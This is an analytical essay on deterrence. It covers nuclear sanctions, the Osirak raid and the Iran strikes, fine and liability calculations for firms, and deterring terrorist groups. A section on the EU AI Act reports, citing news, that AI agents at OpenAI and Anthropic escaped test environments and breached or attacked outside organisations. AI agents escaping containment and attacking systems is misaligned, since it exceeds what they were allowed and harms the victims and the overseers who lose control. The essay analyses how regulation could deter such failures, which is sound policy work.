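A government that expected sanctions and started anyway has little reason to stop when they are imposed. Saunders and colleagues describe two exceptions. The government may have thought sanctions were unlikely, as South Korea and Taiwan did when they began their programmes before the American sanctions laws. Both gave way. Or the sanctions may do more damage than the government expected, perhaps because many countries join in, which helps explain why Iraq backed down and why Iran did for a time. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, similarly concludes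 from American policy towards Pakistan and Taiwan that sanctions can stop a programme if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions.

The government also has to believe that the sanctions will end if it stops. Let A be the value of continuing without sanctions, S the value of holding back, C the cost of the sanctions, and r the chance that they stay in place even if the government complies. Continuing under sanctions is worth A − C, and stopping is worth S − rC. The government therefore stops only when

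(1 − r)C > A − S

In the running example with a 0.30 chance of failure or punishment, A is 10 and S is 0. Sanctions that cost 15 are enough if the government is sure they will end. If it thinks there is an even chance they will stay, they have to cost more than 20. If it is certain they will stay, r is 1 and no sanctions will work, whatever their size, because their cost drops out of the comparison, much as the cost of a shared disaster does in Tan's model of a race.

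In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS, Miller argued that the United States had been raising r for three decades. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, but the sanctions stayed and an American-led invasion overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003. The United States delayed the benefits it had promised North Korea under a 1994 agreement, and abandoned the agreement after North Korea secretly began enriching uranium. Libya's Muammar Qaddafi gave up his programme in exchange for sanctions relief and informal security assurances, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped overthrow him. In 2018 President Trump left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and reimposed sanctions, despite evidence that Iran was complying.

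NATO intervened in Libya because of a civil war, and North Korea had broken the spirit of its agreement. But these reasons may not reassure a government deciding whether to disarm, which cares about what happened to those who did. Miller suggests involving Congress in a deal early, so that the next president is less likely to undo it, and providing relief quickly. He would also put the nuclear dispute ahead of other quarrels, so that a government that gives up its programme does not stay under sanctions for something else. Bell et al. (2023) similarly say the long-term credibility of American nuclear deals depends on agreement between politicians at home, which is now harder to find.

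A government that has not yet started a programme needs less convincing. It already trades normally, so it knows what it gets by holding back.

### Inducements

In the discussion of Miller's book, S. Andrew Coe argued that inducements are the mirror image of sanctions and should work whenever they are generous enough and depend on the target's conduct. He thought American offers had failed with France and Pakistan because both expected to get the benefits whether or not they stopped their programmes. Miller replied that he had never claimed inducements were generally weaker, and that a better offer, such as a stronger formal alliance, might have worked on Pakistan.

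Petrovics compared ten policies towards states with weapons programmes between 1945 and 2012. For each year, the dataset contains the policies a state faced and whether it expanded or cut back its plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium the following year. These are the raw percentages for seven of the policies:

| Policy | Cut back: without the policy | Cut back: with it | Expanded: without the policy | Expanded: with it |
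|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear sanctions | 9.1 | 6.3 | 14.4 | 16.4 |
| Military threats | 8.1 | 7.7 | 14.4 | 23.1 |
| Military disputes | 6.5 | 8.6 | 10.5 | 16.2 |
| Fewer diplomatic ties | 6.2 | 11.3 | 15.6 | 13.0 |
| Civilian nuclear cooperation | 5.1 | 12.2 | 14.1 | 15.5 |
| Limited defence agreements | 6.3 | 13.7 | 14.9 | 14.1 |
| Foreign aid | 9.2 | 5.9 | 15.7 | 12.7 |

Petrovics concludes that lasting cooperation works best and that coercion often backfires. The proposed reason is that a threatened government learns that someone is willing to hurt it, which gives it another reason to want a bomb, whereas a long-term agreement suggests that it may not need one. Aid has neither effect, because a single payment doesn't commit the giver to anything in the future.

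In the statistical model that allows for other influences, civilian nuclear cooperation raised the odds of a cutback by a factor of about 1.8 and had no clear effect on expansion. Military disputes raised the odds of a cutback by a factor of about 2.8, but also nearly doubled the odds of expansion. Sanctions had no clear effect either way, which gives little support to the paper's suggestion that they may be worse than doing nothing. The figure for military threats comes from only 26 country-years, in six of which the state expanded its programme.

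The sample is also a problem. The country totals in the paper's appendix imply that the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, Britain, France and China made at least 32 of the 77 cutbacks. These states probably closed most of their plants for their own reasons. Three quarters of the country-years include a military dispute, so most of the disputes cannot have been raids on nuclear sites. Selection may also make cooperation look more effective than it is, because outsiders tend to impose sanctions on stubborn governments and sign agreements with those already willing to compromise.

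Petrovics's results therefore support including an inducement in most packages, but they do not show that an offer would have stopped North Korea.

### Osirak and the effects of an attack

An attack is the most direct form of denial because it destroys what the target has built, whether or not the target has changed its mind. Attacks on nuclear sites outside a wider war are rare. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. The study found that states were more likely to attack when they feared that the target might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. It found no support for the view that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. A frightened neighbour's threat to attack is therefore believable, even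 if the attack would bring retaliation or condemnation. But the programmes that get attacked are not a random sample. They belong to governments that already looked dangerous, so an attack isn't necessarily to blame if such a government later builds weapons.

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi research reactor near Baghdad. Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route to a bomb, but also led it to start a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. The programme was grossly inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a nuclear weapon.

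Braut-Hegghammer adds in a Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, that international inspectors were monitoring Osirak and that Iraq did not intend to make plutonium for bombs there. Iraq wanted to learn skills it would need if it later acquired a more suitable reactor without inspections. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam responded to the raid by committing to a tenfold increase in scientists and funding at Iraq's main nuclear site. The article uses Osirak to illustrate what the political scientist Scott Silverstone calls the preventive war paradox, in which a military operation succeeds but leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

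The timing and secrecy of Iraq's new weapons programme are hard to explain without the raid. Defenders of the raid can reply that Iraq never got a bomb, but it took the 1991 Gulf War to interrupt the programme, and Israel could not have counted on Saddam invading Kuwait. Their stronger argument is that Iraq was at war with Iran from 1980 and might have started a weapons programme anyway, since nobody knows what Saddam would have done without the raid.

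The running example shows how an attack can succeed as denial but fail as deterrence. Suppose a raid raises the target's estimate of the chance of failure or punishment from 0.30 to 0.50. That would stop the target if the threshold stayed at 0.40. But suppose the raid also convinces the target that it will be attacked again if it stays unarmed, so that S falls from 0 to −25. The threshold then rises to 0.65, above the target's estimate, and the target starts again. If the attacker can make a credible promise of safety that brings S back up to −5, the threshold falls to 0.45 and the target holds back. Braut-Hegghammer likewise concludes that a strike may be counterproductive unless the attacker also addresses the target's fears about its security.

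A state's response to an attack may also depend on the stage of its programme. A state with a few laboratories may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, and may struggle to find a foreign supplier. A state that is partway to producing its own nuclear fuel might or might not rebuild. One that has mastered the whole process can rebuild from its own knowledge, and its officials and scientists have a career interest in doing so. Braut-Hegghammer calls this a plausible hypothesis, and the evidence can't support more than that, because the brief counts only three attacks of this kind: on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in 1942–43, on Osirak, and on a Syrian site in 2007. Writing in 2011, Braut-Hegghammer used Iran as the example of a state that could produce the material for a bomb but whose leaders had not agreed to build one, and warned that an attack might speed up its programme.

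### Iran since June 2025

In March 2025 American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a weapon. In June Israel and the United States bombed its main nuclear sites. Estimates of how far this set back the programme differed widely. A leaked preliminary assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at a few months, while a Pentagon spokesman said in July that it was one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, said that Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. These estimates do not all measure the same thing, since a country can get a few centrifuges running long before it has rebuilt an industry.

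In July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending its cooperation with the IAEA. On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran again, this time hitting Tehran and other cities. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and tightened its control of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil passes. A ceasefire followed on 8 April.

In June the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum to end the war. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reported that Iran would at least have to dilute its enriched uranium, making it less useful for a bomb, and that the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. The two governments set a 17 August deadline for a final agreement and missed it.

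By early December there was still no agreement. In Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026), Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that diplomacy was still possible but that Iran did not trust the United States. To earn that trust, he said, Washington would have to meet seven Iranian demands or take steps to build confidence before the two sides discussed them. Xinhua's *Iran's atomic chief says nuclear talks not authorized by supreme leader* (2026) reports that a day later Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei had not authorised nuclear talks. Eslami also said that no IAEA inspectors were in Iran and that Iran was not considering letting them into the damaged sites.

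An optimist can point out that the attacks damaged plants Iran had spent years building, and that anyone planning to rebuild them has to expect another raid, because the attackers have already come back once. Iran signed a memorandum that would reduce the danger from its enriched uranium, and it still denies wanting a bomb. Even a delay of a year or two may be valuable, since leaders and their priorities can change in that time. On this view, the missed deadline is ordinary hard bargaining by a government with little other leverage.

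A pessimist can read the same months as Osirak on a larger scale. Iran has kept its knowledge, and Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026), a report by Iran's state broadcaster, reports Eslami's claim that the country can rebuild with its own expertise. Iran's security chief has repeated that no enriched uranium will go abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Iran's enemies have attacked it twice while it had no bomb, and a sanctions waiver that the next president could cancel is a weak reason to stay without one. With no inspectors, Iranian leaders may also think they can hide new work more easily.

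Public evidence does not settle which reading is right. Little new construction would be visible whether Iran had given up or was rebuilding in secret. Iranian officials' statements are also weak evidence, because officials would deny wanting a bomb in either case and have reason to exaggerate how easily Iran can rebuild. The optimists would have a much stronger case if inspectors returned and accounted for the enriched uranium, and the pessimists would if Iran kept inspectors out while digging new tunnels.

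Whether the attacks delayed Iran's programme is a separate question from whether they made its leaders want a bomb more, and they may well have done both. The evidence favours the pessimists' view that the June 2025 strikes were not enough by themselves, since Israel and the United States were at war with Iran again eight months later and Washington was soon negotiating over the uranium.

According to Eslami, a committee of the Supreme National Security Council sets the negotiators' position and the supreme leader has the final say. Araghchi's willingness to talk is therefore compatible with Eslami's statement that nobody has permission to talk, and an outsider should not treat either as the government's final position.

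### Leaders moved by national identity

Threats may have even less effect on a leader who does not see the bomb mainly in terms of advantages and disadvantages. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), the political scientist Jacques Hymans asked why so few of the states that could build nuclear weapons have done so. He argued that the decision usually takes an "oppositional nationalist", a leader who defines the nation against a feared enemy and is proud enough to believe that it can stand up to that enemy alone. Hymans compared leaders' speeches in France, Australia, Argentina and India, and argued that fear and pride together push these leaders towards the bomb before they have worked out what they stand to lose.

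Sanctions can make things worse with a leader like this, because they confirm that the enemy is hostile and defying them is a source of pride. In the formula, they raise L a little but also lower S, because giving in under pressure would be humiliating. If Hymans is right, the selection effect is stronger than Miller's argument alone implies, because the leaders who start programmes despite the threat of sanctions will often be the ones who care least about sanctions.

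An analyst can easily misuse this idea by labelling a leader an oppositional nationalist only after the leader has tried to build a bomb. Studying earlier speeches, as Hymans did, reduces this problem. Miller's work is more useful for explaining the majority of governments, which never try to build a bomb, perhaps partly because of the cost. Hymans's theory is more useful for the few that do try. Even an oppositional nationalist needs scientists, money and colleagues, and a deterrer may be able to influence those or delay the work until somebody else is in charge.

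### Which lever for which state

A deterrer needs some idea of why the state wants the technology to choose well between sanctions, attack and inducement. The guide below combines the nuclear evidence with the threshold formula. It is a starting point for an analyst, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| The state is mainly | Lead with | Be wary of | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearful | Security promises and lasting cooperation | Attacks and military threats | Essential from the start |
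| Ambitious | Penalties announced early, and denial | Single payments | Needed once sanctions are in place |
| Divided | A conditional offer that the programme's critics can use | Attacks that unite the factions | Needed in a form the critics can point to |
| Badly informed | Proof that the penalty will follow and how much it will cost | Vague warnings | Usually simple: normal relations resume |

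A fearful state wants the technology because it expects to suffer without it, so its S is already low, and threats can lower it further. Inspections, a promise not to attack and an agreement that the deterrer would be worse off breaking all address that fear. The deterrer can still keep a penalty in reserve, but has to make clear that the penalty applies only if the state goes ahead.

Reassurance is less useful with an ambitious state, which wants prestige or power over its neighbours, because fear isn't its main motive. The deterrer can threaten the state's trade before it has spent much on the programme, restrict the equipment it needs, or offer it another route to the same status. Sanctions have a fair chance of working if the state depends on the deterrer's markets; otherwise, restricting equipment is probably the better choice. An attack makes the most sense against a small programme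 that relies on foreign parts, and the least against one whose scientists could rebuild it themselves.

When a government is divided, the deterrer should consider which arguments each measure would give each faction. Sanctions help critics of the programme if those critics can promise that stopping will bring relief. Without that promise, supporters can answer that the country will suffer anyway, as Japan's army did in 1941 when it argued that the Americans would never yield. Bombing is especially risky when a government is divided, because it may settle the debate in the supporters' favour even if the critics had been winning.

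A state that is badly informed about the penalty it faces is the easiest to influence. South Korea and Taiwan stopped their nuclear weapons programmes after learning that the United States was serious about its threats, and neither had to change what it wanted. The deterrer should show the state how severe the penalty would be and which other countries would join in, preferably before the state has built anything it would hate to give up. Repeating the warning will not help if the state has made its own careful estimate and disagrees.

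Many states fit more than one row. Iran has reason to be fearful after two attacks, and it may also be divided. If the deterrer cannot tell which motive matters most, a conditional penalty and a firm assurance are safer than an attack, because they do less damage if the deterrer misjudges the motive. A threat can be enough on its own when the target hasn't started a programme and already benefits from restraint. Once the deterrer has imposed sanctions or dropped bombs, the target needs a believable account of how they will end.

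## Setting fines and liability for firms

A government seldom needs trade sanctions or air strikes to stop a firm on its own territory, because it can fine the firm and usually make it pay. It is harder to set the fine high enough and to ensure that the people making the decision expect it to affect them.

### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a firm gains G by breaking a rule and keeps that gain even if it has to pay a fine, F. Its net loss when it pays is L = F − G, so G + L is simply F. If the firm gets nothing by complying, its deterrence threshold, G / (G + L), becomes G / F. It complies when p, the chance of having to pay, is above that threshold, which means that

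F > G / p

To deter a violation, a fine has to exceed the firm's gain from it divided by the chance that the firm will have to pay. Economists usually credit this rule to Becker, but his paper *Crime and Punishment* quotes an older version from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wrote that the evil of the punishment must exceed the advantage of the offence.

If a firm would gain $1 billion by breaking a rule and has a 0.3 chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $3.3 billion to deter it. But managers act on the chance they believe in, so if they think it is only 0.1, the fine has to exceed $10 billion. The fine also has to be larger in a race. If complying would cost the firm $0.5 billion by letting a competitor get ahead, breaking the rule is worth $1.5 billion more than complying, and the fine has to exceed $5 billion even if managers know the true chance.

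Many laws cap fines at a share of turnover. For a firm with a turnover of $50 billion, a 3 per cent cap limits the fine to $1.5 billion. The expected fine then exceeds a gain of $1 billion only if managers put the chance of paying the maximum above about 67 per cent.

| Chance of paying, as managers see it | Fine needed against a $1 billion gain | Largest gain that a $1.5 billion fine outweighs |
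|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | $1.5 billion | $1 billion |
| 0.50 | $2 billion | $750 million |
| 0.30 | $3.3 billion | $450 million |
| 0.10 | $10 billion | $150 million |

A firm is less likely to pay a fine than to be caught, since the regulator may lose in court or fail to collect. According to *How to Punish a Corporation*, American enforcement agencies collect well under half of the fines they impose, and the Justice Department collects only 4 per cent. A large firm that wants to stay in business probably pays more reliably than that. But if it expected to pay half of any fine, the $3.3 billion fine would have to double.

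Lawyers and economists often recommend basing the fine on the harm rather than the gain. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, divide the harm by the chance of detection. An act that does $4 billion of damage and has a 0.3 chance of detection would carry a fine of about $13.3 billion. The aim is to let a firm go ahead when its gain is greater than the damage, as with a factory whose products are worth more than the harm its smoke does to the neighbours. This fine is also easier for a regulator to set, because regulators can often estimate the damage but rarely know what the firm expected to earn. For conduct that nobody should engage in, however large the gain, the minimum fine is the gain divided by the chance of paying.

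### Detection or severity

If deterrence depends on the fine multiplied by the chance of detection, doubling either has the same effect. Inspectors cost money, while a larger fine costs almost nothing. Polinsky and Shavell show that, if offenders are neutral towards risk, the cheapest policy is therefore to set the fine at everything the offender owns and catch very few people. They also review reasons this policy can fail. Very heavy penalties may make juries less willing to convict and lead offenders to work harder to hide. Setting the maximum fine for minor breaches also removes what economists call marginal deterrence, because a firm that has committed a minor breach has no further reason to avoid a major one.

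Research on crime also suggests that raising the chance of detection deters more than raising the penalty. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the research arm of the US Justice Department, draws on a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin and calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". *Certainty and Severity of Sanctions in Classical and Behavioral Models of Deterrence* (Entorf, 2012) cites an earlier survey of 20 studies, in which the median estimates linked a 10 per cent rise in the probability of punishment to about 7 per cent less crime, and a 10 per cent rise in severity to about 4 per cent less. In many such studies, it is hard to separate cause from effect, because crime rates also influence how many people the police catch and how harshly courts sentence them.

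Nagin's later review, *Deterrence* (2017), relies on five studies with better designs. In a randomised trial, the imminent threat of a short jail term made people much more likely to pay overdue fines. California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction brings at least 25 years in prison, cut arrests among people with two strikes by about 20 per cent. Longer sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Two studies found no noticeable fall in offending when young people turned 18 and faced adult courts, although one of them found that they knew the risk of jail had risen. Nagin concludes that lengthening an already long sentence achieves little, but also that the certainty of being caught deters people only if the consequences are unpleasant.

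Most of the evidence that severity has a weak effect concerns street crime, and it may not carry over to firms. The last years of a long sentence are far off for a 19-year-old, but a firm has to pay a fine soon and has accountants who can compare $3 billion with $1 billion. Entorf also reports a meta-analysis of 700 studies, which found that deterrence theory fits tax evasion, fraud and speeding well, but not manslaughter. Corporate offences look more like the first three, so firms may respond to both the severity of the penalty and the chance of being caught.

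Nagin's explanation of why the certainty of being caught deters people probably applies to firms too. People who are arrested lose standing with family and employers, whatever sentence follows. Similarly, a firm under investigation can lose customers and recruits before anyone sets a fine. But executives have to notice the risk to be deterred by it, and *How to Punish a Corporation* describes research in which corporate offenders didn't know how the law was enforced and didn't recognise major enforcement cases.

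### What has worked on firms

There is less direct evidence on firms. Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), in *What Works?*, combined 80 results from 58 studies of attempts to deter corporate crime. Among measures used alone, only regulatory policy, such as inspections, had a significant effect on companies, and this result varied with the type of study. Combinations of measures consistently reduced offending by both individuals and companies. Schell-Busey and colleagues recommend regular inspections with some cooperation or education, backed by other tools.

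An earlier review by an overlapping team, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), found that laws, regulatory policies and punishments each had no significant effect on companies. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department guide to what works, uses that review to rate such strategies "Ineffective" in its entry *Corporate crime deterrence*. The research organisation 3ie has high confidence in the 2014 review and low confidence in the more hopeful one by Schell-Busey and colleagues.

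Neither review shows that fines are useless. The studies behind the "Ineffective" rating compared firms at one point in time, and regulators tend to inspect and fine the worst offenders, which can make enforcement look harmful or pointless. *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, adds that the United States keeps such poor statistics on corporate crime that nobody can tell whether enforcement deters enough of it. The case for combining inspections with penalties is reasonable but unproven. None of these studies involves a firm racing for a prize many times its current income.

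A small fine can be worse than none. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six centres began charging 10 shekels, about $3, to parents who were at least ten minutes late. Lateness at those centres roughly doubled, and it stayed high after they dropped the fine. Perhaps parents had seen the teachers' waiting as a favour they shouldn't abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. Or perhaps they had feared some worse consequence and now knew the penalty was only 10 shekels.

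Becker answered the complaint that fines let people buy offences by arguing that prison is also a price, measured in time. The experiment on Haifa parents suggests that attaching a price can weaken other motives for obeying. Similarly, engineers who follow a safety rule because they think it matters might become less committed to it once their firm's finance department starts budgeting for the penalty. But the experiment used small fines, and it does not imply that a fine of several billion dollars would backfire. The practical lesson is to avoid token fines for serious breaches.

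### When a larger fine does not help

A fine that satisfies Becker's rule can still fail to deter a firm if the founder is overconfident, the managers who decide don't bear the cost, or the firm can't pay.

An overconfident founder underestimates p, like the targets in the earlier calculations who halve the true odds. This especially weakens liability for accidents. Suppose a reckless launch would earn an extra $200 million but carries a 1 per cent chance of a $50 billion disaster, for which the firm would have to pay in full. The expected bill is $500 million, so the firm should hold back. A founder who puts the chance at 0.1 per cent expects a bill of only $50 million and launches.

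Audits help because they allow firms to be fined for skipping a precaution instead of for causing an accident. Founders are more likely to misjudge the risks of an untried technology than their chance of being caught by an auditor. If auditors check every launch and have a 0.9 chance of noticing a skipped safety test, a $500 million fine for skipping it costs the firm $450 million on average. Even a founder who thinks the chance is half that expects to lose $225 million, more than the launch would earn. The auditors must be independent, and the test must measure the danger.

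A manager who judges the odds correctly may still risk a fine because the firm would pay it. Suppose a firm would gain $1 billion from a launch but has a 30% chance of paying a $5 billion fine. Its shareholders would lose $500 million on average, so they would want it to comply. But the executive who decides gets a $10 million bonus for launching and would lose $20 million in shares if the firm were fined. The executive's expected loss from the fine is $6 million, less than the bonus, so the executive launches. Personal liability for another $20 million would raise the expected loss to $12 million and reverse the decision, provided that the firm can't reimburse the executive. Personal liability adds less when the decision-maker is a founder who owns much of the company and so already bears much of the fine.

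Lawmakers can hold people liable whenever they cause harm (strict liability) or only when they fall short of a required standard (fault-based liability). Polinsky and Shavell favour the fault-based rule for prison and other costly punishments, because people who meet the standard don't have to be punished. The rule also gives managers some assurance, since an executive who ran the required tests isn't liable even if something goes wrong. But if liability depends on what executives knew, they may avoid learning about the risks. The standard should therefore require them to run the tests and read the results.

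Lawyers call a firm that cannot pay for the harm it causes "judgment-proof". In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the fine can't exceed the offender's wealth, so deterrence falls short whenever the harm divided by the chance of detection exceeds that wealth. A firm with $20 billion might take a 1 per cent risk of doing $500 billion of damage to gain $1 billion. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the most the firm can expect to pay is 1 per cent of $20 billion, or $200 million. Raising the legal penalty above $20 billion would not deter the firm any further, because it could not pay more.

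Compulsory insurance can restore part of the missing deterrent. If the firm had to buy $150 billion of cover, a well-informed insurer would charge at least $1.5 billion for the 1 per cent risk, and the launch would no longer be profitable. The insurer would also want to inspect the firm, since its own money would be at stake. This works only while insurers can estimate the risk and pay the claim. For a disaster too large to insure, any payment would have to be collected before the firm acts, much as with the liability in Tan's race model.

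Licensing avoids the problem by requiring firms to get permission before they start a project. A regulator can revoke the licence of a firm that could never pay for a catastrophe, and can do so before any damage occurs. But licensing delays harmless projects and depends on officials who can tell them from dangerous ones. Regulators also need the power to stop a project under way, because a system may become more dangerous during development than anyone expected when it was licensed. Licensing and stopping projects are both forms of denial, and they deter a firm only if it believes that officials will act quickly.

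### The European Union's first test

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission most of these tools. It can demand information from developers of general-purpose AI, evaluate their models, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office has held these powers since 2 August 2026.

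OpenAI and Anthropic are the first candidates for investigation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that AI agents at both companies escaped from test environments over the summer. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. The European Commission sent both companies questions in October. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January, though a Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies.

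Managers at both companies chose how much to spend on containment, and nobody at either company is known to have chosen to attack anyone. The fine therefore has to be compared with the cost of better precautions. Suppose that spending $50 million more a year would cut the chance of an escape from 10 to 2 per cent. If every escape led to a fine, the fine would have to exceed $50 million / 0.08 = $625 million to make the spending worthwhile. If only half of escapes did, it would have to exceed $1.25 billion, which is close to the cap for a firm with a turnover of $50 billion.

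Legal uncertainty could reduce the chance of a fine much further. The Act exempts research, and both breaches happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law covers models that escape from a test environment, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disputed its scope. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might still count as a failure of risk assessment. If a court applied the exemption, the chance of a fine for similar escapes would fall to zero, and raising the cap on fines would not help. A ruling on the exemption matters more for deterrence than the size of the first fine.

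Both companies disclosed the incidents themselves, and if the Commission fines them heavily, the next laboratory may keep quiet. A firm with a 30% chance of a $1.5 billion fine if it stays silent faces an expected loss of $450 million. It would prefer to report an incident only if the fine for a reported incident plus the damage to its reputation came to less than that. Reducing the fine for prompt reporting and imposing the full fine for concealment would preserve the incentive to disclose.

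The power to restrict sales may deter a developer more than the fine does. A firm that earned a fifth of its $50 billion annual turnover in Europe would lose $10 billion in sales if it were excluded from that market for a year. But exclusion is a weak threat when the firm uses a model only internally, for instance to speed up its own research.

The cap also depends on a firm's current turnover, but a developer may be racing for future earnings. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion while preparing to go public. That figure deserves a heavy discount, but even a small improvement in the odds of leading such a market could be worth far more than 3 per cent of current turnover.

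### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants the United States to act earlier in the process. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation based on five principles: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI can be used to improve itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

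These measures address the failures described above better than a larger fine would. An embedded evaluator with an employee's access can correct an overconfident founder and would make a breach harder to hide. A power to block training works even on a company that could never pay for the damage. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily, but this doesn't restrain competitors that decline to do the same, and Anthropic can stop when it becomes expensive.

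*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the proposals had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called them "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026), meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. An established developer can spread the cost of audits and evaluators over billions of dollars of revenue, which a new competitor can't do. Karpf had objected to Amodei's earlier essay in September on different grounds. He agreed that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely and that regulation can change incentives, but he did not think the industry should police itself, least of all under the guidance of the company then winning the race.

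The objection is strongest against the requirements with high fixed costs. It is weaker against the waiting period, which would hold back whoever has the strongest model and give rivals time to catch up. Anthropic could still benefit if the rules came into force just after it had taken the lead, or if its own staff wrote the tests. Congress could reduce both dangers by exempting small developers whose models pose little risk, and by having people with no stake in the companies set the standards. Amodei's motives are relevant to who should write the rules, but an overconfident or judgment-proof developer may need rules whatever his motives are.

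### Disagreement inside the laboratories

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use, which a ban on sales would not cover. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

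The report suggests that a threat may persuade a laboratory's safety team long before it persuades the executive who approves a launch, but it doesn't establish how many employees hold each view or that either company has broken a rule. A regulator can give the doubters more influence by requiring a named safety officer to approve each release and by protecting the officer from dismissal.

Employees also affect the chance of detection. If 22 people know about a breach and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^22, or 68 per cent. If every report leads to a fine, that is just above the 67 per cent needed for a $1.5 billion fine to outweigh a $1 billion gain. Colleagues don't decide independently, though, and those who own shares in the company lose money when it is punished. A reward can offset that loss. The US Securities and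 Exchange Commission pays qualifying informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects in large cases, and even the lower rate would be $150 million on a fine of $1.5 billion.

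## Deterring small groups

A fine can deter a firm that has money, an address and a future it wants to protect, but a small group may have none of these, and its members may be ready to die. The evidence on threatening such groups is limited and comes mostly from terrorism. The American research firm NSI (2024) traces the study of deterring terrorists back little more than two decades, whereas scholars have studied deterrence between states since the 1940s.

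### What a group can still lose

The Bush administration's 2002 National Security Strategy declared that "traditional concepts of deterrence will not work" against terrorists. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2005) identified three arguments for this view: terrorists are irrational, they care enough about their goals to die for them, and states can't retaliate against people they can't find.

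Members who are willing to die have little to lose if caught, so L is small, and a group with no known location is hard to catch, so p is small. A group that values success at 40 and would lose only 5 if caught is deterred only if its chance of being caught exceeds 40/45, or 0.89. If its members count death as a gain of 10, L is −10 and the threshold rises to 40/30, which is above 1, so even certain death would not deter them.

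Trager and Zagorcheva reply that this argument covers only the bomber in the last moments before an attack. A large attack also needs leaders, financiers, suppliers and sympathisers, and some of them have a lot to lose. Investigators can sometimes trace a financier after an attack if their government makes it a priority. The planning also takes time. Mohamed Atta began planning and recruiting in Hamburg for the attacks of 11 September 2001 as early as 1996, and the plotters spent five years arranging money, visas and flying lessons.

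Threats work better early in this process because the plotters are less sure of success. Suppose a recruit counts a successful attack as a gain of 40 and prison as a loss of 60. If the plan is nearly ready and has an 80 per cent chance of working unless the police step in, the recruit's threshold, the chance of prison above which joining isn't worthwhile, is 32/(32 + 60), or 0.35. At the start, when the plan has only a 10 per cent chance of working, the threshold is 4/64, or about 0.06. Early preparations are harder to detect, but the police don't need to catch many people at that stage to deter the rest.

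People willing to die for a cause may still be deterred by threats to that cause. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), a rebel group in the southern Philippines, had mainly local goals but had cooperated with al-Qaida and its regional ally Jemaah Islamiah. After September 2001 the United States threatened to put the MILF on its list of terrorist organisations. In November 2002 the MILF promised to help arrest about 100 suspected members of the two networks, and it later gave the Philippine army intelligence on another armed group. The threat was at best a partial success, though Trager and Zagorcheva regard it as successful coercion. In October 2003 the American ambassador was still warning the rebels that their area would lose $30 million in aid unless they cut their links with Jemaah Islamiah.

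Their other example shows that a bargain can limit violence for a decade and then fail. In 1996 Hezbollah agreed to stop attacking targets inside Israel, and Israel agreed not to attack Lebanese civilians. Trager and Zagorcheva judged that the deal had generally held, but a few months after their article appeared, a Hezbollah raid across the border set off a war.

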